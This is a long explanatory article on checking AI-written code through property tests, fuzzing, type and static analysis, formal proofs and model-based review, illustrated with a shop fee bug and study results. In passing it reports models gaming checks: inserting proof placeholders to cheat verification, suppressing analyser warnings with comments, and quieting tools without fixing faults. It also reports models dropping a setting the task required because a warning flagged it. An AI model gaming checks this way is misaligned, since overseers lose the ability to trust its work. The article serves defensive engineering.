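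Almost all candidates turned out to be false alarms. Meta used hand-written rules and a panel of language models to discard the least likely ones, which cut the reviewing work by about 70%. When a candidate looked promising, someone on the team sent the engineer a short message describing how the code's behavior had changed and asking whether the change was intended. Of 41 engineers who received one in September and October 2025, eight confirmed a bug, and four of those bugs would have caused serious failures. The other 33 dismissed the question in a few minutes at most. Meta runs the system only on changes that another model has marked as high-risk, which may explain why so many of the bugs were serious. Eight bugs are too few to support a general rate, and the share of bugs the system catches can't be calculated without a count of those the tests missed.

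These tests take their provisional expected result from the old code, and the engineer decides the final one. A new function has no old version to compare with. The method would also miss the handling-fee fault, because the customer with $60 of goods and a $15 coupon paid $48 both before and after the change. The change should have lowered the total to $45, but only someone who knew what the owner had asked for could have written that figure into a test.

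## Property-based testing, differential testing and fuzzing

To test the handling fee with an example, someone has to work out that a customer with $60 of goods and a $15 coupon should pay $45. A general rule can replace that calculation. The owner bases the fee on the order total before discounts, so a coupon should never change whether a customer pays it. A computer can generate thousands of orders, price each one with and without a coupon, and report any order where the fee changes. It will very likely generate an order like the $60 one, even though nobody thought of that order beforehand.

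Property-based testing runs code on many generated inputs and checks a general rule, the property, on each result. Differential testing runs two programs that should agree on the same inputs and examines every disagreement. Fuzzing feeds a program random or malformed input and checks for crashes and hangs. The oracle, which is the means of judging whether a program behaved correctly, is the property in property-based testing and the other program in differential testing. In fuzzing, it is little more than the expectation that the program does not crash or hang.

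### From a rule to a failing input

The dollar sign in the more plausible version of `is_joined_pair`, `^[a-z]+_[a-z]+$`, lets a final line break through, so the function accepts "a_a\n". Few people would think to write a test for that. The following test finds it with Hypothesis, a Python library for property-based testing:

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

LOWER = "abcdefghijklmnopqrstuvwxyz"

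@given(st.text(alphabet="abA_\n", max_size=8))
def test_allowed_characters(s):
    if is_joined_pair(s):
        assert all(c in LOWER + "_" for c in s)
```

The generator, in the line that begins with `@given`, makes strings of up to eight characters from a, b, capital A, the underscore and the line break. The last two lines define the property that every character in a string the function accepts must be a lowercase letter or an underscore. Hypothesis runs the generator repeatedly and checks the property on each string.

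Suppose the property fails on "bba_ab\n". Hypothesis then shrinks this input, which means reducing it to its simplest failing form. It deletes a character or swaps one for a simpler one, runs the test again, and keeps the edit only if the test still fails. Hypothesis removes the extra letters, changes any remaining b to an a, and reports "a_a\n", in which every character is necessary for the failure. The line break stays because without it the function would be right to accept the string and the test would pass.

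This property leaves much of the function's behavior unspecified. A function that rejects everything satisfies it, and so does the version that accepts "aa_bb_cc". The programmer can add a second property, that the function accepts any two generated groups of lowercase letters joined by an underscore, and a third, that every accepted string contains exactly one underscore. A function that accepts "_bb" would still pass all three.

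### Rules worth testing

People who don't know what a program's correct output is often know how two outputs should be related. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe et al., 2025) lists several such relations for an AI agent to look for. One is the round trip, in which converting data into another form and back should return the original data. In an Amazon software library, the agent tested a function that splits a table of names and values into chunks. Putting the chunks back together should restore the table, but the function returned the first chunk repeatedly. A table with two entries was enough to show the fault.

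Invariance means that a certain change to the input should not affect the result, as with the coupon and the fee. The tester doesn't need to know the correct fee for any order.

The third kind is agreement with a simple model, such as a plain list that stands in for a complicated database. After every operation, the two should have the same contents. Keefer (2026), in slides for the testing company Antithesis, describes a test that fills a registry of users up to its limit, checks that every user is in it, and then checks that it refuses one more. If the generator makes the same user twice, this test can fail because nobody had decided whether a repeated user takes up a second place.

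### A second program as the oracle

A simple model can be a complete program in its own right. This reference for `is_joined_pair` splits the string at each underscore and checks every character, without using a pattern:

```python
def reference(s):
    parts = s.split("_")
    return (len(parts) == 2
            and all(len(p) > 0 for p in parts)
            and all(c in LOWER for p in parts for c in p))

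@given(st.text(alphabet="abA_\n", max_size=8))
def test_matches_reference(s):
    assert is_joined_pair(s) == reference(s)
```

Given "a_a\n", the function returns true, but the reference returns false because it splits the string into "a" and "a\n" and finds the line break. Comparison with the reference can also expose a function that accepts "aa_bb_cc" or "_bb", or one that rejects everything, so it can catch more errors than the three properties together.

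A disagreement shows that at least one program is wrong, but not which one. Two programs can also agree when both are wrong. If the programmer had checked each part of the string with Python's built-in `islower()`, both programs would accept "a_a\n", even though their code is very different. This is because `islower()` ignores characters that have no upper or lower case, so it returns true for "a\n". The shared error here is a coincidence, but two versions written by one model might contain the same error because of a common misunderstanding.

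Writing a reference implementation is worth the work mainly when the real program is complicated to make it fast and the reference can be slow and simple. Often a reference already exists, such as an earlier version of the program or a competing product that follows the same standard. A team porting a codebase to another language can compare the new program with the old one.

### Choosing the inputs

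A good oracle is no help if the generator never makes an input that fails. Suppose a simple generator makes strings of exactly four characters and chooses each one at random, with equal chances, from a, b, A, the underscore and the line break. There are 5⁴ = 625 such strings. Only those made of a letter, an underscore, a letter and a line break expose the fault, with a or b as each letter, which makes 2 × 2 = 4. The chance of meeting at least one of them in *n* runs is 1 − (621/625)ⁿ. Other generators do much better or much worse:

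| What the generator makes | Inputs that expose the fault | Chance in 100 runs | Chance in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four characters from a, b, A and underscore | None | 0% | 0% |
| Four characters from all 128 ASCII characters | About 1 in 397,000 | 0.03% | 0.25% |
| Four characters from a, b, A, underscore and line break | 4 in 625 | 47% | 99.8% |
| A valid string plus one of those five characters | 1 in 5 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

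The best generator in the table starts from a valid string and damages it slightly. Writing it requires some understanding of the function. The four-character generators also can never test a string with three groups, because the shortest one, "a_a_a", has five characters.

Hypothesis chooses its inputs less randomly than this. Keefer notes that it deliberately repeats values and searches the code for constants to try. For the shop's fee, an order drawn at random from all whole-cent amounts up to $100 is exactly $50.00 about once in 10,000 tries. A tool that finds the 50 in the code can try it immediately and catch a `>` that should have been `>=`.

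AI agents make the same kinds of mistakes with generators that people do. In *PBT-Bench*, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted 365 faults in 40 Python libraries, choosing faults that ordinary random inputs almost never trigger. Agents had to read each library's documentation and write property tests that failed because of the faults. Of the nine models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the most faults (83.4%), Claude Opus 4.8 found 81.2%, and the weakest found 42.1%. In a sample of failed attempts, 31% failed because the agent had filtered out the inputs that would trigger the fault, and another 31% because the generator's range of values didn't include them. In a test of `is_joined_pair`, a harmless-looking line that discards strings containing spaces or line breaks would filter out the inputs that trigger the fault.

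The instructions also mattered a good deal. When asked only to write a failing test, Opus 4.8 usually stopped after exposing one fault and found 39.3% of the faults overall. Most of its gain came from telling it to use Hypothesis and to test the whole documented specification.

### Property checks on generated code

A property can sometimes catch a misunderstanding that an agent has written into both its code and its tests. *Use Property-Based Testing to Bridge LLM Code Generation and Validation* (He, Shao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that splits a number into its prime factors. For 12, it should return 2, 2 and 3. A model that overlooks repeated factors may write code that returns 2 and 3, and then a test that expects the same. But the code would fail a test that requires the factors to multiply to the original number, because 2 × 3 is 6.

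He et al. built a system in which one agent writes code and another writes up to five properties and 20 extra inputs for each problem. If a property fails, the first agent gets the shortest failing input and tries again, for up to five rounds. They tested the system on short Python exercises and on LiveCodeBench, a set of 880 programming-contest problems, using models that newer ones have long since surpassed. They used hidden tests to check whether the final code was correct.

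On LiveCodeBench, the strongest of the three models solved 64.4% of the problems unaided and 74.5% with property checks. The best competing method, in which the model explains and debugs its own code, reached 72.5%, so the advantage of property checks was small. It was larger on MBPP, a collection of basic exercises, at 81.2% against 74.4%. Solutions were correct 74.5% of the time when the agent received the shortest failing input and 71.5% when it received the longest, which suggests that models, like people, benefit from small examples.

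In the experiment, models were also better at writing checks than at writing solutions. On the hardest contest problems, one model solved 1.1% at the first attempt but wrote accurate checks for 48.9%, though an accurate check may cover only part of the task. With the strongest model, the share of programs that ran normally but gave a wrong answer fell from 25.3% to 10.5%. The share that stopped with an error rose from 4.6% to 11.8%, partly because failed property checks count as errors. This is an improvement because an error is much easier to notice than a wrong answer from a program that runs normally.

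Property tests also find faults in code that has passed ordinary tests. In *Can LLMs Test Their Own Code?*, Holloway, Wang and colleagues ran model-written property tests on short programs by Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 that had passed their unit tests, and between 2.8% and 15.3% of the programs failed. On one of the two problem sets, 3.6% to 7.4% failed even though they had also passed a larger, hidden set of tests. When the team checked failures by hand, 26% of them exposed real bugs in the benchmark's reference solutions.

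Property tests can't necessarily replace example tests. *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (2025) compared the two on 16 short problems. A tianpan.co blog post, *Property-Based Testing for LLM Outputs* (2026), cites a rise in detection from 68.75% to 81.25% when testers combine them. That is an increase from 11 problems caught to 13, which the post calls more than a rounding error.

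### An agent let loose on 100 packages

Not long ago, models were poor at writing property-based tests. According to Maaz and colleagues, *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?* (2023) found that only 41% of the tests generated with the best model and prompt ran without error and passed on the existing code. The tests captured at most 21% of the properties in the documentation.

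Maaz and colleagues gave the job to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Claude Opus 4.1, a model from August 2025. The agent read a module's code and documentation, looked for properties, wrote Hypothesis tests and ran them. When a test failed, it assessed whether the code or the test was at fault, and it wrote a report only if it classified the failure as a real bug. Their instructions told it to test only behavior that was explicitly claimed for the code.

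The team ran the agent on 933 modules from 100 Python packages, including some of the most widely used. These were existing libraries rather than newly generated code, so the results show how well an agent can search for bugs, not how many bugs generated code contains. The agent produced 984 reports. Two of the researchers checked 50 of them and judged 56% to be valid bugs, and 32% to be valid and worth reporting to the maintainers.

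Those shares are uncertain. With only 50 reports in the sample, the true share of valid bugs could plausibly be between 42% and 70%. The sample also left out the fifth of the reports that a model had scored lowest, so the share among all 984 is probably lower. The two reviewers often disagreed at first. Their agreement was 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, which shows how hard it can be to tell a bug from a peculiarity in someone else's library.

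Ranking the reports helped considerably in picking out the valid ones. After the first review, the team wrote a better scoring guide and had the model grade every report again. Of the 21 reports with full marks, 18 were valid, and 17 of those were worth passing on. The team sent five bugs to maintainers, who merged fixes for three. One of the bugs was in NumPy, Python's main numerical library, where a function that should return only positive random numbers sometimes returned negative ones.

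The whole search cost $5,474, or $5.56 per report. Maaz and colleagues estimate a cost of $9.93 per valid bug. The same calculation gives about $17 per bug worth reporting, not counting the time people spent sorting out false alarms.

### Fuzzing programs that agents wrote

Random testing began with a much cruder oracle, which was whether the program crashed or hung. Barton Miller and two colleagues introduced fuzzing in 1990 by feeding random characters to Unix utilities and checking for these failures. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (Shafique, Miller and Heymann, September 2026) used the method to compare code written by agents with established code written by people.

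Claude Code agents, led by Opus 4.8, wrote new C versions of ten Linux utilities, including `grep`, which searches text, and `make`, which builds software. The agents worked from the manuals and public tests, and could not read or run the originals. They also could not fuzz their own work, since that would have let them prepare for the final test. The models may have seen the originals in training, though the researchers found no noticeable similarity between the new code and the originals.

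The team then tested both versions of each utility with two methods. The older method sent random data and random options, in 4,280 test cases. The newer one used AFL++, a tool that starts from sample inputs and alters them at random. AFL++ tracks which parts of the program run, keeps any input that reaches a new part, and alters that input further. This helps it get past the early checks that reject most random data. Each method found crashes that the other missed.

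| Version | Crashes | Hangs | Total failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 15 | 4 | 19 |
| Written by agents | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Tracing the failures to their causes makes the agents' own code look even better, because only one failure was unique to it. Both crashes and one of the hangs came from older libraries that the human-written versions also use. Another hang, in the calculator `dc`, occurred in both versions because they will try to compute an extremely large power if asked. The failure unique to the agents' code was in `ptx`, which makes indexes. Their version used such a slow method that a 2.6-megabyte file without line breaks took more than ten minutes.

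But some of the agents' programs avoided crashes by supporting less. The human-written `dash`, a command shell, crashed on an unusual nesting of two features. The agents' version doesn't support that nesting and reports a syntax error. The agents' file-transfer program avoided a crash in a library because it ignores accented letters and other non-ASCII characters typed at its prompt.

More seriously, a program can run without crashing and still not do its job. The agents' `make` passed all the tests that agents had written for it, and more than 20 rounds of checking by other agents, even though it could build little beyond a simple C program. The team discovered this when they tried to build the Linux kernel and 17 other pieces of software with it, and they spent about another week on repairs. In `less`, which displays text one screen at a time, eleven options did nothing, although 1,217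 of 1,221 tests passed. Fuzzing would not have revealed any of these problems, because a missing feature doesn't cause a crash. It would not have found the fault in `is_joined_pair` either, since the function returns "true" for "a_a\n" without crashing.

Shafique and colleagues arrived at the 24 failures by replaying and debugging the tools' reports and merging duplicates. They do not say how many reports they discarded, so their study has no figure comparable to the 56% from Maaz and colleagues. Some sorting was necessary, because a program waiting for more input looks just like one that has hung.

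### Where the methods fail

Faulty code can pass thousands of runs against a weak property, which gives a false sense of safety. He and colleagues guard against this by testing whether each check accepts answers they know to be right and, where they have one, rejects a wrong answer from an earlier attempt. *Tensor-Algebraic Property Skeletons* (2026) describes a system that inspects agent-written tests before running them and rejects any that use an invented property or leave out the oracle. This removes empty tests, but a property from an approved list can still be too weak to catch the fault.

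Properties can also inherit a mistake from the code. An agent that reads the version of `is_joined_pair` with the repeating group might conclude that any number of groups is allowed, and then confirm this on a million strings. For this reason, the system in *Agentic Evolution of SQL Test Generators* (2026), which tests databases, has one agent decide what to test and another write the code for it. He et al. also present their properties as independent of the code, but their instruction for writing the checks includes the candidate solution, so a mistake in the solution can carry over to the checks. Deriving properties from the requirements is safer. Kiro's *Does your code match your spec?* explains how Kiro, a coding tool from Amazon, turns a written specification into properties. An agent writes that specification too, so the user has to check it carefully.

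A new feature such as the shop's $50 rule may have no reference program, and an agent asked to write one may misread "before discounts" the same way. A partial rule, such as the one about coupons, is often the best substitute.

Slow programs limit the number of runs. A thousand calls to `is_joined_pair` take a fraction of a second, while a thousand runs of a ten-minute build take almost a week. Programs that remember earlier actions are even harder to test, because the generator has to produce a sequence of actions in the right order. In the experiment by Jing and colleagues, the eight models in the main comparison found an average of 66% of the simplest faults and 51% of those that involved several operations. Opus 4.8 found 88% and 76%. These figures exclude faults that depend on files, networks or clocks, which these tests handle badly. Random input can also do damage. A shell that receives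 random commands might restart the computer, so Shafique and colleagues ran such programs in isolated containers.

Finally, a check may fail because of an intentional difference. If the reference for `is_joined_pair` checked each character with `islower()`, it would accept "é_a", which the pattern rejects, and only the programmer could say whether é counts as a lowercase letter. The agent in the study by Maaz and colleagues had the same problem with a Python date library. It tested the reasonable rule that Easter falls on a Sunday, but the library returned a Friday for 2480. The maintainers replied that this was intended because the function was using the older Julian calendar, though they agreed that it was confusing.

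## The case for type checks, static analysis and proofs

A property test that runs pricing code on a million generated orders checks only those orders. Type checkers, static analysers and proof checkers work from the program's text instead, so their results can hold for every order a customer might place.

A machine also applies a rule the same way to every line of a 900-line change, often within seconds. Advocates of these tools therefore want to use them to block whole classes of defect before a person reads anything, much as Google runs generated edits through a parser and a build in its large migrations. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) go furthest in *A benchmark for vericoding*, where they imagine that compilers, which turn source code into runnable programs, will one day prove the code correct as a final step, and that people may only have to write specifications, which are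 precise statements of what a program must do.

These tools can give false alarms, which are warnings about code that is fine, and they can miss defects.

### Two kinds of money

A type checker rejects operations on the wrong kind of value. In the shop's code, the amount before discounts and the amount after them are both plain numbers, so the checker accepts either one anywhere. A programmer can make it keep them apart:

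```python
from typing import NewType

BeforeDiscount = NewType("BeforeDiscount", int)   # in cents
AfterDiscount = NewType("AfterDiscount", int)     # in cents

def handling_fee(goods: BeforeDiscount) -> int:
    return 0 if goods > 5000 else 300
```

If the order record declares that `subtotal` holds an `AfterDiscount` amount, the checker reports an error at `handling_fee(order.subtotal)`, regardless of the misleading field name that the reviewers missed.

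The checker misses the other fault, the `>` that should be `>=`, because both comparisons produce true or false. It also relies on the field being declared with the right type. If the agent that renamed the field had declared it as `BeforeDiscount`, the types would have matched and the customer with the coupon would still have paid the fee.

### Following data through a program

Some static analysers trace where a value comes from and where it goes. This function looks up orders by a name that someone has typed into a web page:

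```python
def find_orders(db, name):
    query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name + "'"
    return db.execute(query)
```

A visitor who types `' OR '1'='1` makes the condition true for every order and gets them all. The code passes a type checker because the name and the query are both text. The analyser marks `name` as untrusted where it enters the program, carries the mark to `query`, and reports an error when the marked text reaches `db.execute`. The usual fix is to send the name separately from the query, so that the database never treats the name as a command.

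After that repair, any visitor can still type a neighbour's name and read her orders, because the function never checks who is asking. The analyser misses this fault because a missing check creates no dangerous flow to trace. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) lists missing permission checks and faulty business logic among the defects that pattern-based rules can't detect. Such rules also raise false alarms. For example, a simple analyser may flag the joined-up query even if `name` can only come from a fixed list inside the program.

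How often static analysers catch insecure code depends heavily on the code. Lunghi and colleagues ran two common analysers, Bandit and Semgrep, on Python programs written by models. In one set of tasks, the analysers flagged at most 5.6% of the programs that worked but failed a security test. In another set, built from tasks whose solutions tend to trigger warnings, they flagged at least 80% of the insecure programs, but 39% to 52% of the working programs they flagged were judged secure.

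### Proving a rule for every input

A proof checker accepts code only if it comes with a proof that the code meets its specification. Here is the fee in Dafny, a programming language with a proof checker built in:

```dafny
method HandlingFee(goods: int) returns (fee: int)
  ensures goods >= 5000 ==> fee == 0
  ensures goods < 5000 ==> fee == 300
{
  if goods > 5000 { fee := 0; } else { fee := 300; }
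}
```

The two `ensures` lines are the specification: no fee for goods worth 5,000 cents or more, and a fee of 300 cents for anything less. Dafny passes the code and the specification to an automatic solver, which looks for an amount where the code breaks the specification. It finds 5,000, so Dafny rejects the function. Once someone changes `>` to `>=`, Dafny accepts the function, which is then guaranteed to meet the specification for every whole number of cents.

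Larger programs need more help from the programmer. In Dafny, and in Verus, a similar tool for Rust, programmers often have to add hints for the solver. In Lean, they write the proof step by step and Lean checks it. Bursuc and colleagues say formal verification is rare because of this work, and they tested whether language models could do it instead. They gave models a specification without any code, asked for a program and a proof, and returned the checker's error messages after each failure. The models had five attempts on most tasks. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean.

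These rates can't be used to rank the languages, because the Lean set includes about 4,000 tasks that the other two sets lack, and those tasks can require several functions to work together. The rates also date from September 2025, when models were improving fast. Over the preceding year, success at proving existing Dafny code correct had risen from 68% to 96%.

Some models tried to cheat, so Bursuc and colleagues searched every answer for tricks they had seen models use and for placeholders such as Lean's `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof. They rejected any answer that contained either.

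### A proof is only as good as its specification

If someone deletes the second `ensures` line, Dafny will accept a function that returns 0 for every order. The shop would then collect no fee, even though the proof is sound. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of their translated specifications and found a handful that allowed similarly trivial solutions. Sometimes a model had lost part of the meaning while translating from another language, and sometimes the people who wrote the original specification had left out part of their own description.

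In that experiment, the models received the specification. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark of classical algorithms in the same three languages, describes verified code generation as producing an implementation, a specification and a proof. If one model supplies all three and misreads "before discounts" as "after discounts", the proof will still succeed.

Somebody has to compare the specification with what the owner asked for, and this saves work only if the specification is easier to read than the code. The specification for a fast sorting program is easier to read, because it only has to require that the result is in order and contains the same items as before. The two-line specification for the handling fee, however, is about as long as the function itself. Bursuc and colleagues note that in earlier benchmarks the specification sometimes just repeats the algorithm, which makes it no easier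 to read than the program.

Even a complete specification covers only the code it is attached to. If the checkout passes `HandlingFee` the amount left after the coupon, the customer with the coupon pays the fee again, even though the function does exactly what Dafny proved it would. The team could extend the specification to the checkout, and then to the code that loads the order, but eventually the verified code has to exchange data with an unverified database or browser.

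### Checking code while the model writes it

A team can use any of these tools as a gate before the merge. It can also give the tool's warnings to the agent as feedback for revising its code. Or it can turn the tool's rules into a constraint, which checks the program while the model is writing it and rejects any piece that can't lead to a valid program. A false alarm at a gate mostly wastes time, because the gate doesn't alter the code. Feedback and constraints change what the model writes, so a false alarm can turn a working program into a broken one.

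*Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks types while a model writes TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types. An ordinary type checker needs a finished program, so the researchers wrote one that works out whether an unfinished program can still be completed into a well-typed one. In one example, the model has written `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number but `parseInt` expects text. The checker rejects `, 10)` and accepts `.toString()`, which turns the number into text. Models write code in short pieces called tokens, and after a rejection the system draws another token from the model's list of likely ones.

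The team tried this on two collections of short exercises with six open models, all since surpassed. Compile errors fell by an average of 75% on one collection and 52% on the other. The share of programs that passed their tests rose by only 0.3 to 3.4 percentage points, because fewer than one in ten had failed to compile without the constraint.

The experiment's design also favored the constraint. The checker doesn't cover all of TypeScript, so Mündler and colleagues kept every program that compiled without the constraint and applied it only in a second attempt at the others. Some of the gain may have come from the second attempt alone.

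Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, applied the same constraint to every program from the same six models, and functional correctness fell in almost every setting. On one set of problems, the best model passed the tests for 82.3% without the constraint and 72.3% with it. Its share of programs that compiled also fell, from 98.1% to 90.9%, partly because some attempts ran out of time or space. With the constraint, a weaker model, CodeLlama, produced more programs that compiled (94.9%, up from 92.6%) but fewer that were correct (46.5%, down from 50.3%).

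The damage came from the constraint forbidding some valid programs. In one exercise, the natural solution calls a function named `isPalindrome` and defines it further down, which TypeScript allows but the constraint doesn't. The model had already written `is`, so it completed the name as `isNaN`, a built-in function with a different purpose. The finished program was well typed but incorrect. The constraint would have rejected 23% of the compiling programs that the smallest model wrote unaided.

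Biagiola and colleagues then built a constraint that accepts every valid file in TOML, a simple format for settings. The constraint raised the smallest model's share of exactly correct answers from 31.3% to 48.1%. A larger model gained one percentage point, and a newer one, Qwen3-Coder-Next, stayed at 62.5%. When they changed one rule to forbid the optional space before an equals sign, Qwen3-Coder-Next's share fell to 1.9%. Constraints seem most useful for weak models and for languages simple enough to describe completely.

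### Repairing code against warnings

Feedback is easier to set up because it works with ordinary analysers and with models whose inner workings can't be inspected. In *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop*, Blyth, Licorish and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, revise its answers to 470 Python tasks for up to ten rounds in response to warnings from Bandit and Pylint. Bandit checks for security faults, and Pylint checks for errors, risky habits and poor style.

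Lunghi and colleagues tested several kinds of feedback on three models, the most capable of which was DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. In a method they call Steering, Semgrep checks the program after each new line. If it raises a warning, the system deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the warning and some advice to the model's instructions, and lets the model continue.

The table shows results before and after feedback, using Steering for DeepSeek. Pylint's errors, which include broken syntax and failed imports, are the closest equivalent here to compile errors.

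| Share of programs | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash |
|---|---|---|
| With a Pylint error | 20.4% → 14.5% | Not measured |
| With a Pylint warning | 54.6% → 10.8% | Not measured |
| With a security warning | 44.7% → 14.3% | 90.0% → 31.1% |
| That work | 38.2% → 47.8% | 96.3% → 82.2% |
| That work and are secure | Not measured | 52.5% → 64.4% |

Warnings fell steeply in both experiments, but functional correctness rose in one and fell in the other. Blyth and colleagues also told GPT-4o which tests had failed, and they never replaced a program that passed its tests with one that didn't, so the analysers can't explain all of the improvement in their experiment.

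On 73 tasks chosen because analysers tend to flag their solutions, DeepSeek broke some working programs but ended up with more that were both working and secure. A language model decided which programs were secure. This is difficult to judge, and two human experts who labelled 50 of the programs agreed on only 33. DeepSeek reached almost the same result, 63.5%, by criticising and revising its own code without any analyser, though it had to write about ten times as much. The other two models, both from the older Qwen2.5 family, did not improve significantly with any of the methods. They could often swap one library for a safer one, but they tended to break the program when a repair required reorganising the surrounding code.

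An analyser can be used to guide a model's rewrites in a repair loop or, more simply, to help choose the best of several separate drafts. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) compared the two methods using the same number of model calls. The repair loop did better only on the analysers' own issue counts, and a judge rated its code lower on every model. Analysers may therefore be more useful for choosing between drafts than for guiding rewrites.

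### What Google learned about warnings

The oldest objection to static analysis is alarm fatigue, in which people who see too many useless warnings stop reading them. Google tried to make FindBugs, a Java analyser, part of its engineers' routine in 2006, 2009 and 2011, and failed each time, according to AcaWiki's summary of *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*. In the article, Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues (2018) explain why engineers ignore such tools. The analyser may not be part of their normal work, or it may run too slowly. Engineers may not trust its warnings or know what to do about them, or the bug may be possible in theory but never occur in practice.

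Google responded by showing the warnings inside code review. Authors who have just sent a change for review already expect to revise it, so a suggestion then is only a small interruption. In 2018, Sadowski and colleagues reported that engineers were voluntarily fixing thousands of issues a day before the code was merged. When Facebook began to run an analysis on each change and show the results in code review, engineers fixed over 70% of the reported bugs, according to TechBeacon.

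Google also limits which checks may appear. According to Sourcegraph's *Notes on code security at Google*, a new check must be one that engineers can understand and easily act on and that could improve the code significantly, and fewer than 10% of its warnings can be "effective false positives". Engineers can click "Not useful" on a warning, and the team behind an unhelpful check has to improve or remove it.

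Google counts a warning as an effective false positive if the engineer takes no action on it, even if the warning is correct and she just didn't understand it. A mistaken warning that leads her to write the line more clearly doesn't count.

Google's measure of false positives works because engineers refuse to act on bad advice, which coding models do much less often. Lunghi and colleagues included tasks in which a web server has to accept connections from outside its own machine, a setting that a Semgrep rule flags as risky. They instructed the models to put the task first if it conflicted with a warning, but in 79 of 83 cases the models removed the setting, which blocked the outside connections the task required. By Google's measure, a warning that an agent always obeys has no false positives, however much working code it breaks. Lunghi and colleagues recommend filtering out warnings that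 contradict the task before the model sees them. They also suggest letting the model contest a warning if it can justify the flagged code from the specification.

### Code that only quiets the tool

Another objection is that a model may learn to satisfy the analyser without improving the program. Lunghi and colleagues tested four analyser-guided methods, each with three models. The methods significantly raised the share of programs that worked and produced no warnings in all 12 combinations, but significantly raised the share that worked and were secure in only two.

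Blyth and colleagues unintentionally give a good reason to rerun the tests after every repair that an analyser prompts. GPT-4o had written a function that counts the rows in a database table, and the analyser warned that the function inserted the table's name directly into the query. In the revised version, the query is `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM ?`, with the name supplied separately, and they count the warning as resolved. But the database is SQLite, which doesn't allow a placeholder for a table's name, so the query fails every time. The function catches the error, prints a message and returns nothing. One test on a real table would have exposed the failure.

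An agent can also leave the fault in place and switch off the warning. In Python, the comment `# type: ignore` hides a type error on that line, and `# nosec` hides a Bandit warning. People need these comments for false alarms, so a team can't ban them entirely. It can set the gate to block any change that adds one or loosens the analyser's settings until a person has reviewed and approved it.

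## The case for review by a second model

A language model can compare a shop owner's request to waive the handling fee on orders of $50 or more before discounts with the code, and report any mismatch. An ordinary static analyser has no rule about such a fee, and until recently only a person could make this comparison.

The main argument for a second model is speed. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025), a post from OpenAI, argues that coding systems already write more than people can thoroughly check, and that nobody can assume the code is correct. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the company's engineers each produce three times as much code as a year earlier, and that developers at its customers skim many changes instead of reading them closely. A model can read every change soon after an agent writes it. It can also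 search the whole codebase for code the change affects, and run the program to confirm a suspected bug. People would then have time for the changes that need their judgment.

A second model's ability to search the codebase may matter as much as its speed. OpenAI's *Datadog uses Codex for system-level code review* (2026) reports that Datadog wanted reviews to consider how a change affects connected systems, which a reviewer can't learn from the edited lines alone.

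### From a change to a comment

Suppose the shop runs such a reviewer on the 40-line fee change. The reviewer first gathers context. The line `if order.subtotal >= 50` looks correct by itself, so the reviewer has to find where the program sets `subtotal`, which is in a file the change doesn't touch. There it finds that the program subtracts the coupon before setting `subtotal`.

Next it proposes possible defects. In Anthropic's tool, several agents do this in parallel, each looking for a different class of fault. One agent might flag that the fee could depend on the discounted amount, and another that an empty order could crash the checkout.

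The tool then tries to confirm each suspected bug. A trial order with $60 of goods and a $15 coupon returns a $3 fee, which confirms the first. An empty order goes through without an error, so the tool drops the second. Teams can also set a standard of evidence for this step. One of Anthropic's example rules requires any claim about behavior to cite a line of code rather than rely on a name, which is the mistake the human reviewers made with `subtotal`.

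Finally, Anthropic's tool removes duplicates, ranks the remaining findings by severity and posts them as comments on the relevant lines. It doesn't approve or block the change. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can also review changes. OpenAI says that on GitHub, Codex posts only findings from its two highest priority levels. A review by Anthropic's tool takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average, so a team with 1,000 changes a month would pay $15,000 to $25,000 a month, or more if it reviews each change several times.

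The reviewer can catch the fee fault only if it has the owner's request. If the change's description is just "waive the fee from $50", charging the fee to the customer with the coupon is a reasonable reading.

### Why rare defects mean many false alarms

Precision and recall measure how good a reviewer is. Precision is the share of its comments that are right, and recall is the share of the defects it finds.

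Suppose again that 30 of 1,000 changes have a subtle defect, and that the model flags 80% of the defective changes and 10% of the sound ones, with one comment on each. It flags 24 defective changes and 97 sound ones. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is 24 out of 121, or about 20%, so engineers read about four false alarms for every real defect it flags.

The same model would look excellent on a benchmark in which half the programs are faulty. With 500 faulty and 500 sound programs, it would raise 400 correct alarms and 50 false ones, for a precision of 89%. In general, if a share *d* of the changes is defective and the model flags a share *r* of those and a share *f* of the sound ones, its precision is *dr* / (*dr* + (1 − *d*)*f*). When defects are rare, most of the alarms can be false even if *f* is small.

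This is why the confirmation step matters. Suppose it removes nine in ten of the false alarms, but also a quarter of the real defects, because the model can't reproduce them. That leaves 18 real defects and about 10 false alarms, which raises precision to about 65% and lowers recall to 60%.

Anthropic lets users of its command-line version choose between precision and coverage. At the lowest setting, it reports only the findings it rates most certain, and higher settings cover more. OpenAI favors precision to keep developers' trust, according to ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025). Google's trouble with ignored warnings suggests that this is sensible, but favoring precision also lets more defects through. OpenAI also found that broad instructions "could easily create noise" and that a few rules tied to particular parts of the code worked better.

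### OpenAI's critic models

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) provided the first strong evidence that models could do this work. A team at OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model, to point out errors in code that ChatGPT had written. Contractors edited ChatGPT's answers to plant subtle bugs and described each bug as if they had caught it in review. They then ranked several critiques of the edited code. The team trained another model to predict these rankings, and trained CriticGPT to write critiques that this model scored highly. The planted bugs gave the contractors specific errors to look for when they judged a critique.

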